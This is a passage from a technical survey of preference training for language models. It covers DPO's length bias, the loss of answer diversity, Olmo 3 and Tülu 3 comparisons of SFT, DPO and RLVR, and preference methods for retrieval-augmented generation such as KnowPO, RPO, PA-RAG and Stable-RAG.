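Preference training often makes answers longer, and both the data and the loss contribute. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) traces part of the growth to preference datasets in which longer answers tend to get higher scores. A model trained on such data learns to favor longer answers, whichever loss is used.

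DPO's loss adds to the bias toward longer answers. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) measured this loss on 1,000 random pairs during training and found it larger when the chosen answer was the longer one. DPO therefore gives more weight to those pairs.

Likelihood displacement may explain the imbalance. If training has lowered the log-probability of every token by 0.02 and β is 0.1, a chosen answer of 300 tokens has an implicit reward of −0.6 and a rejected answer of 200 tokens has −0.4, for a loss of 0.80. With the lengths reversed, the loss is 0.60. The first pair therefore gets more weight, even though the model has learned nothing about either pair.

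Several methods address one cause or the other. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, SamPO samples tokens so that longer answers do not count for more in the loss, while Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning adds length limits to the prompts in the data. Other methods subtract a length penalty from the reward. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) found that such penalties shortened answers only to a limited extent in repeated rounds of DPO. The paper's method, which aims to stop the preferences in the data from drifting between rounds, shortened them more.

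Efforts to correct reward models' bias toward long answers can also go too far. Some newer reward models prefer short answers, even wrong ones, and *One Bias After Another* links this preference to training data that developers had curated to remove the earlier bias. Preference training also doesn't always make a model's answers longer. The larger Apertus model gave shorter answers after online DPO.

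### Less varied answers

After post-training, a model's answers to the same open question become more alike. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured this at each stage of Olmo 3 7B. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and used a separate model to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much this variety changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety. The Think version reasons in writing before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly.

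| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same sequence of methods but lost variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the SFT data explains this, since it came from only two teacher models for Think and from more sources for Instruct. DPO removed little variety from Think because little remained after SFT. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the SFT data, because the SFT stage of Instruct started from the Think SFT model and the two versions used different preference pairs.

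Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, traces the loss of variety mainly to DPO. In the Zephyr series, the share of questions on which all sampled answers fell into a single group was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. Average uncertainty about the next token fell from 1.175 to 1.055 and then to 0.776. In Tülu 3, the share of single-group questions was only 0.5% after DPO and reinforcement learning. These results are consistent with the Olmo figures if the data at each stage matters as much as the method. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports that reading. It found that SFT could either increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and dataset.

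Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a coding test, compared with 57% to 64% on mathematics and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. In creative writing, the trained models' stories beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but they were much more alike in meaning, though their wording was more varied.

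The loss of variety makes repeated sampling less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers to grade-school mathematics problems improved the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4, although Think, at 93%, had little room to improve.

### How the loss and the data narrow the answers

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) attributes the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. As in the formula for idealised ranking accuracy, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. If raters split 80/20, β is 0.1 and the reference model favours neither answer, the odds for the majority's answer are 4¹⁰ to 1, so the policy gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. The objective produces this result even when the labels perfectly reflect what people want.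 A lower β makes the loss of diversity worse, as *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) also notes.

Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts with separate weights, β for keeping answers likely under the reference model and α for keeping them varied. With a neutral reference model, the exponent becomes 1/α, so setting α to 1 reproduces the 80/20 split. They found that quality drops when α is that high, perhaps because much disagreement between raters is noise that a model should ignore. Intermediate values worked best, but the resulting answers are far from proportional. With β at 0.1 and α at 0.2, the model still gives the majority's answer 99.9% of the time.

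The data narrows the answers too. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer familiar-sounding text. In 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer whose two answers had the same correctness rating, raters scored an answer as more helpful when a base model found it more likely. If raters add α times the reference model's log-probability to an answer's true reward (a different α from the one above), the optimal policy becomes proportional to

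π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(true reward / β)

The team estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, so two equally good jokes with reference probabilities in a 60:40 ratio would appear about 94% and 6% of the time. This probably overstates the effect, because the team estimated α from average log-probabilities per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

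To increase variety without more training, *Verbalized Sampling* also proposes asking the model for several answers with their probabilities instead of one answer. In creative writing, this made the results 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how a trained model is used cannot fix the loss of variety by itself, but they mainly tested switching off the Think model's written reasoning, which did not restore variety. A different prompt seems to produce some answers that the trained model can still write but rarely gives when asked for just one.

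## What the step adds between imitation and later reinforcement learning

Preference alignment can make a model more sycophantic and its answers less varied. These drawbacks would be hard to justify if developers could get the same gains by continuing SFT or by going straight to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether each answer is right. The most direct evidence on both alternatives comes from Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI's open model family, because its developers trained versions with and without the preference stage.

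### More SFT on the same answers

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started from a 7-billion-parameter development model that had completed SFT on long written reasoning. They collected answers to a new set of prompts from two reasoning models, Qwen3 32B and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. They continued SFT on one copy of the development model using the 32B model's answers, and trained another copy with DPO to prefer those answers to the 0.6B model's. The table shows the average over ten benchmarks and four of the individual scores.

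| Model | Average | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (coding) | GPQA (science) | IFEval (precise instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 70.3 | 71.0 | 67.0 | 45.1 | 79.7 |
| More SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 | 61.0 | 55.1 | 40.2 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 75.7 | 72.6 | 48.4 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3 32B (chosen) | 83.2 | 80.3 | 89.6 | 64.7 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | 35.1 | 11.2 | 34.4 | 27.2 | 62.3 |

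More SFT lowered all ten scores. DPO raised seven and lowered three, with the largest loss on IFEval.

The team conjectures that the chosen answers were weaker than those the model had already learned from, so imitating them no longer helped. Contrasting them with much worse answers still helped, as the delta learning hypothesis predicts. But Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers, scores 13 points higher than the model in training, so its answers could be weak only compared with the SFT data. That data came from other strong models, and for much of the code and instruction-following data, the team kept only answers that passed a check.

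The change in prompts may also have contributed, since mathematics problems made up about 38% of the SFT examples but only about 10% of the final preference prompts. Further SFT on that mix could have eroded mathematical skill, although DPO on the same prompts improved it. In this experiment, imitating these particular answers could not replace DPO, though better demonstrations might have done more.

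Preference tuning improved mathematics and coding in Olmo 3, so its purpose can be broader than matching human tastes. People had mainly seen it as a way to match those tastes, and most developers of open reasoning models had skipped it. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes SFT as teaching form, preference tuning as teaching taste, and RLVR as teaching judgement.

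The DPO model also solved more AIME problems than the SFT model when given up to 32 attempts at each, even though its answers were less varied. This suggests that DPO did more than raise the success rate on problems the model could already solve. A test with hundreds of attempts would be stronger evidence, since the SFT model might solve the same problems with more attempts.

Interconnects' *Olmo 3* (2025), the newsletter post announcing the model, suggests that DPO helps the model settle on more stable reasoning strategies. None of these scores directly tests that explanation.

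### With and without RLVR

Ettinger and colleagues also ran RLVR for 1,000 steps from both the SFT model and the DPO model. The averages cover the same ten benchmarks.

| Training | Average | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 69.6 | 67.8 | 45.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 74.6 | 75.1 | 48.6 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RLVR | 71.9 | 70.0 | 70.7 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
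| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 74.1 | 73.2 | 73.4 | 50.2 | 82.3 |

DPO added 2.6 points without RLVR and 2.2 points when RLVR followed, so RLVR did not make it redundant. DPO improved competition mathematics, coding and science more than RLVR did, but it weakened precise instruction following, which RLVR then improved.

On these averages, RLVR reaches a higher final score after DPO than directly after SFT, but its gain is slightly smaller (1.4 points against 1.8). DPO gave the model a better starting point without making RLVR more effective, although the paper states that RLVR yields greater improvements after DPO.

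Each row comes from one training run, so repeating the training could change the 2.2-point advantage. Evaluation noise alone is unlikely to explain it, because the paper's noise estimates imply an error of roughly 0.3 points in the difference between two averages.

Later RL can also make up for skipping DPO on some tasks. After RLVR, the SFT and DPO models scored the same on Omega, a mathematics benchmark that RLVR targeted, and the SFT model came close on AIME 2025. The DPO model kept its lead on AlpacaEval, which RLVR did not improve. The team later extended the 32-billion-parameter model's RLVR run from 750 to 2,300 steps, and its scores were still rising. The comparison between the SFT and DPO models covered 1,000 steps, so it cannot show whether a model without DPO would catch up in a run that long.

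DPO made a larger difference to Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers directly. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 12.7 on AIME 2024 after SFT, 35.2 after DPO and 67.8 after RLVR. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the scores were 30.6, 51.1 and 61.7. SFT had left Instruct much weaker at reasoning than Olmo 3 Think, so it had more to gain from both later stages.

The preference stage can also prepare a model for RLVR by controlling the length of its answers. For Instruct, the team removed chat and multi-turn pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This lowered some scores after DPO, especially in mathematics, but RLVR then progressed more steadily and produced a better model. The team suspects that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000-token limit during the 7-billion-parameter model's RLVR run.

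More preference data does not always help. AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic scores rose up to about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs and then levelled off or fell, while AIME 2024 scores kept improving. The team therefore tuned the size of the dataset.

DPO takes little computation, which makes this kind of tuning practical. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, trying a full set of DPO learning rates took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per run. The SFT trials used 1,024 GPUs for 36 hours, and extending the RLVR run took 21 days on 224 GPUs.

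### What DPO added in Tülu 3

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used the same order of stages a year earlier in *Tülu 3* and reported scores after each one. They chose DPO over PPO because it was simpler and took less computation to experiment with. The last column averages DPO's gain over the nine benchmarks other than AlpacaEval 2 that all three models share.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | DPO's gain on the nine other benchmarks |
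|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 2.0 |
| 70B | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 1.2 |
| 405B | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 | 0.3 |

DPO accounts for most of the improvement in the full averages after SFT, but much of its gain comes from the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2. The 405-billion-parameter model's win rate on that benchmark rose from 30.4% to 49.8%, while its average on the nine other benchmarks barely changed. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 63.4 to 59.9 after DPO and rose to 67.3 after RLVR.

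In this series, DPO improved chat at every size but added less to other skills as the models grew. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and Lambert and colleagues used somewhat different preference data for each. DPO also lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's safety score from 93.1 to 87.2. These scores show what each stage added to the one before, but not what RLVR would have achieved without DPO.

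### Why SFT usually comes first

A model learns little from comparing two useless answers, and under GRPO it learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. If a share p of the model's answers to a prompt are good and the rest are bad, two samples contain one of each with probability 2p(1 − p), and a group of eight contains both kinds with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Share of good answers | Two samples differ | Eight samples include both kinds |
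|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 18% | 57% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 2% | 8% |

In the first row, nearly all the computation used for sampling is wasted. SFT can move a model from that row to the middle rows. The last row shows why developers also remove problems that have become too easy. Before training the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think with RLVR, the team dropped problems that the model solved in more than five of eight attempts.

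In their survey of post-training, Zhao and colleagues distinguish between making useful answers reachable and changing the probabilities of answers the model can already reach. They note that SFT can do either, while preference training on stored answers usually does the second. A single unlikely step can put a long solution out of reach, because a model that never takes that step never practises the ones after it.

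Preference pairs written by stronger models avoid the sampling problem because they supply the good answer. But DPO can leave that answer unlikely, as in likelihood displacement, whereas SFT directly raises its probability.

SFT is sometimes a major stage of training. For Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues ran it on 9 million examples so that reinforcement learning could refine skills instead of building them from nothing. They wanted the model to answer in a format that checking programs could read, gain experience with every type of task, and handle long conversations. After SFT alone, the model scored higher than the base model developers' own fully trained version on AIME 2025 (90.8 against 84.2) but lower on GPQA (68.2 against 73.9). SFT also took more computation than any other stage for which the team had figures.

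The type of SFT also matters. Ettinger and colleagues trained an intermediate 7-billion-parameter Instruct model with and without a first round of SFT on written reasoning. The extra round raised its average over ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8, even though the finished model did not write out its reasoning. Scores improved most in mathematics, science and coding, and hardly changed on AlpacaEval.

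### Tests that skip or merge SFT

DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that reinforcement learning can work without SFT. Its R1-Zero model went straight from pretraining to GRPO and learned to reason at length. But DeepSeek used it to seed reasoning behaviour for the main model, R1, which went through SFT and reinforcement learning, then a second round of each.

Ettinger and colleagues released similar models, called Olmo 3 RL-Zero, to help researchers study how pretraining data affects reinforcement learning. These models are "without SFT" only in a loose sense, because the last part of the base model's pretraining deliberately included instructions and written reasoning, the kind of text that SFT would provide. Success from such a base model shows that some tasks don't need a separate SFT stage, but not that a model can do without examples.

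The evidence for merging SFT and preference alignment into one stage is weaker. In the comparison of losses described earlier, the original one-stage ORPO did worse than SFT followed by ORPO's preference term.

### The recipes in use

In the November 2026 talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) divides the history of post-training recipes into four periods. The first began in 2022 with InstructGPT's three stages. In 2024, Llama 3 and Tülu 3 added more stages, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In 2025, DeepSeek-R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning central. In 2026, developers began training many specialist models and merging them into one. Lambert argues that recipes changed more in the past year than in the previous three.

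The position of the preference stage now varies:

| Model | Order of training |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Rufus-Air | SFT, six rounds of reinforcement learning on specific skills, reinforcement learning against a preference reward model |
| Mellum 2 | SFT, RLVR |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | SFT, separate training of specialists, distillation into one model |

The reasons for the first two orders are compatible. DPO trains on stored pairs, so the policy has no live score to exploit, and the stage can come early and improve the starting point for RLVR. Chang and colleagues use their reward model last to limit over-optimisation. They chose it over DPO because they wanted to reward the policy's own new answers.

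Chang and colleagues' rule concerns how easily a policy can exploit a reward, not whether a program calculates it. Their instruction-following stage comes before two stages with programmatic checks, even though it uses a language model as judge. They reasoned that the model already followed instructions fairly well and so had little room to exploit the judge. They saw no serious exploitation.

Later training can undo the effects of an early preference stage. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think won 69.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons after SFT, 78.6% after DPO and 74.2% after RLVR. After the extended RLVR run, it was back at its SFT score of 69.1%. The Instruct version fell from 69.7% after DPO to 59.8% after RLVR. These declines occurred even though RLVR for both models included chat prompts scored by a language model. Putting preference training last avoids this problem but can damage the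 skills that earlier stages taught.

Mellum 2, a coding model from the software company JetBrains, has no preference stage. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) explains that a program can check the model's answers to every prompt in the reinforcement learning data, so training doesn't need a reward model, whose errors could dominate it. The roughly 260,000 prompts cover code, mathematics, tool use, instruction following, reasoning and knowledge.

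This is a good reason to avoid a reward model when reliable checks exist, but it doesn't rule out DPO, which has no separate reward model. Olmo 3's RLVR data covered similar skills, and DPO still helped. The explanation also separates checkable from uncheckable tasks too sharply, because Mellum 2's checking system includes a language model that grades free-form answers.

### Specialists distilled into one model

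According to Lambert, Xiaomi introduced the newest of these recipes, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, with MiMo-V2-Flash. Developers first train one model with SFT. They then use older post-training methods to turn copies of it into specialists in different domains. Finally, one student model writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them.

When one model is trained in stages, later training for mathematics can erode an earlier gain in chat, because both change the same weights. Training separate specialists avoids this interference until distillation, when the student must still fit all the skills into one set of weights. For example, a chat specialist's training could then include preference training, while a mathematics specialist might use only RLVR.

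Lambert lists DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models as later models trained with the method. Outsiders can do little to check how closed models were trained. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that post-training data had not been released for any of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Chang and colleagues write that even reports on open models usually omit the details another team would need most.

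Lambert cites estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that put post-training and reinforcement learning at 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computation in late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024. The estimates do not separate preference training from RLVR, so they cannot show whether preference training's share has grown or shrunk.

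## Preference training of a model that answers from documents

When retrieved documents are part of the prompt, a preference pair compares two answers to the same question x and documents d. The DPO loss can stay the same, with P(y | x, d) in place of P(y | x). It is harder to make pairs that teach the model when to rely on the documents.

### Where the two answers come from

Developers usually obtain the two answers by changing what the model sees:

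- The model answers once from memory and once with the retrieved documents. If only one answer is correct, the two make a pair.
- The model answers with some useful documents missing or with irrelevant ones added. The incomplete answers that result become the rejected ones.
- The model answers several times with the same documents in different orders, and a correct answer from one order is paired with a wrong answer from another.

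For training, developers then usually pair both answers with the same prompt, so an answer the model wrote without documents can become the chosen answer to a prompt that contains them. Most of these methods need no human raters because question-answering datasets include reference answers for comparison.

### One knowledge conflict, from question to pair

*KnowPO* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example question of who the Democratic candidate was in the 2024 US presidential election. The model has memorised "Joe Biden". A retrieved passage reports that Biden left the race on July 21 and that Kamala Harris became the presumed nominee. It also names possible running mates, including Pete Buttigieg.

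KnowPO's prompts contain four documents in random order. If one of them answers the question, the other three do not. The example gives three kinds of pair:

| Documents in the prompt | Chosen | Rejected | Error that the pair discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Harris passage and three that do not answer the question | Kamala Harris | Joe Biden | Ignoring the documents |
| The same four | Kamala Harris | Pete Buttigieg | Taking the wrong name from the documents |
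| Four that do not answer it, one of them about the 1968 election | Joe Biden | Hubert Humphrey | Using an irrelevant document |

The rejected names in the last two rows are illustrations. To build the dataset, GPT-4 picks a plausible wrong answer from the documents.

The chosen answer in the last row was out of date by then. KnowPO labels answers by their source, whether or not they are true. It chooses the document's answer whenever the documents contain one, and the memorised answer otherwise. Some documents contain a false answer that GPT-4 invented, and KnowPO chooses that answer too. This teaches a model to follow its documents even when they are wrong.

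Retrieval Preference Optimization (RPO; Yan, Liu and Ling, 2025) labels answers by correctness instead. Suppose a model has memorised "Kamala Harris" as the answer to a question, but the retriever returns an article from June 2024 that still names Biden. KnowPO would label Biden as the preferred answer, while RPO would label Harris. RPO's rule is closer to what users want, but it is harder to learn because the model needs some clue about which source is right.

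### RPO's three objections to DPO

Yan and colleagues argue that plain DPO is poorly suited to conflicts between the documents in the prompt and the model's memorised answer. One of their objections is that the reference model already leans towards the answer in the documents, so the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model works against the memorised answer even when it is correct. This is true, but the penalty discourages every change that preference training makes, and developers can weaken it by lowering β.

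Another objection is that the normalising constant no longer cancels. Yan and colleagues score the memorised answer given the question alone, and the document-based answer given the question and documents. Subtracting the two rewards then leaves

β · log Z(x) − β · log Z(x, d)

Developers cannot compute this difference. The algebra is correct, but the constants differ only because the two answers are scored on different inputs. If both answers are scored on the same question and documents, both rewards contain β · log Z(x, d), which cancels as in the original DPO derivation. A generator in a RAG system already has the documents in its prompt, so scoring both answers with that prompt is the natural choice, and RPO's own loss does the same.

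The remaining objection is that, even with the shared prompt, the model would rarely write the memorised answer with those documents in view, so training might raise that answer's probability without making it the preferred answer. This is the ranking threshold described earlier, and its importance depends on the gap between the two answers' initial probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives the document's wrong answer a probability of 90% and the correct memorised answer 1%, a difference of 4.5 in log-probability. With β at 0.1, the correct answer becomes the more likely one once the DPO loss for the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.49, which is not hard to reach for a short answer.

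Yan and colleagues' proof that the wrong answer remains the most probable assumes that training can change each log-probability by only a small, fixed amount, but the DPO loss sets no such limit.

### The added term for the documents

RPO rewards the documents as well as the answer. Its objective treats the model as if it produced both, and the optimum gives a reward of

r(x, y, d) = β · log[π(y | x, d) / π_ref(y | x, d)] + β · log[π(d | x) / π_ref(d | x)] + β · log Y(x)

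Here π(d | x) is the probability that the language model would write the documents' text after reading the question. This probability serves as a rough measure of relevance, since the model does not write the documents. Y(x) sums over all answers and all sets of documents. It depends only on the question, so it cancels when two answers are compared, even if they used different documents.

The loss used in training is

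L_RPO = −log sigmoid(h(y_c) − h(y_r) ± (β/|d|) · log[π(d | x) / π_ref(d | x)])

Both implicit rewards h are calculated with the documents in the prompt, and |d| is the documents' length in tokens. The sign is positive when the document-based answer is correct and negative when the memorised answer is. Training therefore raises the probability of helpful documents given the question and lowers that of misleading ones.

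RPO's loss does not follow from the reward above, because it scores both answers with the documents but keeps the document term for only one of them. If both answers share the same documents, the document terms cancel along with Y(x), leaving plain DPO. If the memorised answer has no documents, its probability should be π(y | x). We can best treat the loss as DPO with an extra training signal, and only experiments can show whether that signal helps.

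The signal is also weak. With β at 0.1, raising the log-probability of every document token by 0.1 adds 0.01 inside the sigmoid, whereas widening the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities by 5 adds 0.5.

### What each phase of RPO contributes

Yan and colleagues train the model in two phases. The model first answers questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real Google queries, once with retrieved documents and once without. They keep the questions on which exactly one of the two answers is correct and use them for SFT. The fine-tuned model then answers again, and they select a new set of questions by the same rule and train the model on the resulting pairs of correct and incorrect answers with the RPO loss.

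The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama 2 7B on four question-answering tests. Every row uses retrieval.

| Training | PopQA | NQ | TriviaQA | RGB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard RAG) | 48.8 | 22.0 | 52.5 | 91.6 | 53.7 |
| SFT without the filter | 46.9 | 38.2 | 48.8 | 80.0 | 53.5 |
| SFT on conflicts | 51.3 | 36.0 | 54.3 | 94.6 | 59.1 |
| SFT on conflicts, then DPO | 53.6 | 43.5 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 61.3 |
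| SFT on conflicts, then RPO | 55.8 | 45.3 | 57.6 | 97.3 | 64.0 |
| RPO without SFT | 52.5 | 34.9 | 50.1 | 90.6 | 57.0 |

The paper's headline gain of 4 to 10% over standard RAG matches its results for Llama 3 8B, which improved by 3.7 to 10.6 percentage points. The paper reports no DPO or plain SFT run for that model, so those gains reflect the combined effect of the whole recipe.

For Llama 2, the average rose by 10.3 points. SFT on the filtered conflicts accounts for 5.3 of them, switching to preference pairs for 2.2, and the document term for 2.7. Without the filter, SFT helped on NQ, the source of the training questions, but hurt on the other three tests.

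The DPO model had the same SFT phase and filter, so comparing RPO with it is a fair test of the document term. But each result appears to come from one training run, and more than half of the term's total gain comes from TriviaQA. Self-RAG, another method, scored 68.9 on that test, well above RPO, although it calls the model 2 to 11 times per question, while RPO calls it once.

Better evidence for the document term comes from PopQA questions for which all the retrieved information was wrong, which is the situation the term is meant for. On these questions, standard RAG answered 18.6% correctly, DPO 19.3% and RPO 23.5%.

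### Plain DPO with balanced contexts

Changing the data may also be enough to teach a model when to distrust its context. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) kept the standard DPO loss. They looked for questions that a model answered correctly on its own but wrongly after a misleading hint, and used the correct answer as the chosen response and the wrong answer as the rejected one. They then reused each pair with four versions of the prompt, which added a misleading hint, a correct hint, irrelevant text or nothing to the question.

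Misleading hints overturned 35.0% of Qwen3 4B's correct answers before training and 16.3% afterwards. For Llama 3.2 3B, the share fell from 31.5% to 20.6%. Neither model lost accuracy under the other three prompts. When trained only on the prompts with misleading hints, Llama became much worse at answering with correct hints. SFT on the same four prompts and chosen answers also made models more resistant to misleading hints, but they lost some accuracy elsewhere.

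These hints are simpler than a set of retrieved documents. The chosen answer is also the same under all four prompts, so a model could fit the data while ignoring its context. Such pairs can protect what a model already knows, but they are poorly suited to training it to learn new facts from a document.

One-sided pairs had a similar side effect in a model that reads both text and images. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) describes DPO on 1,834 pairs that preferred the true answer to an answer based on altered visual evidence. After training, the model relied slightly less on the image when the inputs were in one order, and its existing bias towards the text became much stronger when they were in the other.

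### PA-RAG: complete answers, noise and citations

A generator may also need to combine several documents and cite them correctly. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *PA-RAG*, train for this with SFT followed by three rounds of DPO, each with its own kind of pair:

- For informativeness, the prompt contains up to five useful documents. The chosen answer, written by GPT-3.5, includes every reference answer. The rejected one is an incomplete answer that the generator wrote after some of the documents had been removed.
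- For robustness, the prompt also contains four documents without the answer, two on the topic and two unrelated. The chosen answer is the one written without this noise, and the rejected one is an incomplete answer that the generator wrote with it.
- For citations, the prompt includes the answer up to a faulty citation. The chosen text is the corrected citation and the rejected text is the faulty one. A separate model checks whether the cited documents support the claim.

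The table shows how often Llama 2 7B's output contained the reference answers, averaged over four datasets, in percent.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3 |
| SFT | 51.0 |
| SFT, informativeness | 55.9 |
| SFT, informativeness, robustness | 57.4 |
| SFT, informativeness, robustness, citations | 57.6 |
| SFT, robustness, informativeness | 56.2 |
| SFT, robustness only | 37.0 |
| SFT, both kinds mixed in one round | 44.7 |
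| SFT, then more SFT on the chosen answers from both | 44.7 |

Most of the improvement in correctness came from preference training, but citations improved mainly during SFT. The share of statements fully supported by their citations rose from 21.9% to 72.8% after SFT, and then to 76.1% after all three rounds of DPO.

The order of the rounds mattered a lot. Training on robustness pairs alone seriously harmed performance, but training on them after the informativeness round improved it slightly. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model must learn to use documents before it can learn which ones to ignore. The results fit this explanation but do not rule out others, such as an unstable training run.

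The last row of the table is a useful control because SFT used the same chosen answers as DPO. SFT did much worse, which shows that the rejected answers carried information. But DPO may also have learned something unintended from them. GPT-3.5 wrote the chosen answers and a Llama model wrote the rejected ones, so any consistent difference between the two models' writing also predicts the label, as with the single-pair data that Curci and colleagues criticised. The SFT phase, which used GPT-3.5's answers, should have made the two styles more alike.

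### Choosing between two finished answers

With RPO, the model resolves a conflict between its memory and the documents while writing a single answer. In *Optimizing Knowledge Integration in Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Self-Selection*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) separate answering from choosing. The model answers once from memory and once with documents, explains both answers, then reads them and picks one. This trains the model in written judgement, which ordinary preference pairs leave out.

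GPT-3.5 wrote two answers to each of 11,756 questions, and the researchers kept the 3,756 questions for which exactly one answer was correct. In training, the prompt shows both answers in random order, and the chosen output is the correct one. The researchers also added answers to similar questions as rejected outputs, which increased the data to 21,928 pairs.

| Mistral 7B, accuracy in percent | NQ | TriviaQA |
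|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 51.0 | 59.8 |
| Selection without training | 50.2 | 62.8 |
| Selection after DPO | 53.6 | 67.0 |

Each test had 500 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The improvement on TriviaQA is clear, but the one on NQ could be due to chance. On TriviaQA, the trained model also wrote better answers with and without documents, so its improvement does not come only from choosing better.

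Weng and colleagues examined 100 of the remaining errors on TriviaQA. In 51 cases, neither the model's memory nor the documents contained enough information. Only 12 errors came from the model picking the wrong answer when the other was right. The error rate was 33%, so perfect selection would raise accuracy by only about 4 points. The method also has to generate text three times per question, and the paper does not compare DPO with SFT on the same data.

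### Ext2Gen: copying out the evidence first

A model can easily miss useful passages in a long prompt, so *Ext2Gen* (Song, Choi and Kim, 2025) trains it to copy out the relevant sentences before it answers. Each prompt contains one relevant passage, placed at random among up to 25 irrelevant ones. Eight models with at least 3 billion parameters answered about 18,000 such prompts, and the researchers paired better answers with worse ones. In one set of 120,000 pairs, they ranked answers only by whether they contained the correct answer. In another set of 150,000, they also considered how similar the wording was to the reference answer.

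A GPT-4o judge found the correct answer in 73.3% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs before training and 76.3% after SFT on the best answer to each prompt. DPO raised the figure to 88.9% with the smaller set and 86.0% with the larger one. Before training, the model reached 91.8% when it received only the relevant passage, so DPO recovered most of the accuracy lost to irrelevant passages.

The paper reports that the model trained on the larger set matched this ideal case on an average of four measures. The tie depends on a word-overlap measure that the pairs in that set directly rewarded. The comparison with SFT is also uneven, because SFT used one answer per prompt and DPO used several pairs.

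### Stable-RAG: the same documents in another order

Reordering the retrieved documents can change the model's answer. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B five documents and always placed the one containing the answer first. Reordering the other four could still produce a wrong answer in 50.8% of 1,000 sampled cases.

Five documents have 120 possible orders. Stable-RAG runs the model on every order but stops before it writes anything, and groups the runs by the similarity of their internal representations. The model then writes one answer for each group, which takes much less computation than writing all 120. What happens next depends on the answers:

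| Answers across the orders | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | not used | not used |
| Some correct | The most common correct answer | The most common wrong answer |
| All wrong, though the documents contain the answer | The reference answer | "I don't know" |
| All wrong, and the documents do not contain the answer | "I don't know" | The most common wrong answer |

The next table gives the share of outputs that contained the reference answer, averaged over three datasets and two retrievers, in percent.

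| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain RAG) | 45.7 | 48.1 |
| SFT | 42.1 | 41.2 |
| Standard DPO | 50.3 | not reported |
| Stable-RAG | 52.3 | 50.3 |
| Stable-RAG, writing answers for all 120 orders | 52.9 | 51.1 |

SFT made both models worse than no training. Most of Llama's 6.7-point gain came from ordinary DPO. In each DPO pair, the preferred answer was the reference answer, or "I don't know" if the question was unanswerable, and the rejected answer was a sampled wrong one. Pairs based on document order added 2 points. They improved results in five of the six combinations of dataset and retriever and slightly worsened them in the sixth, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent.

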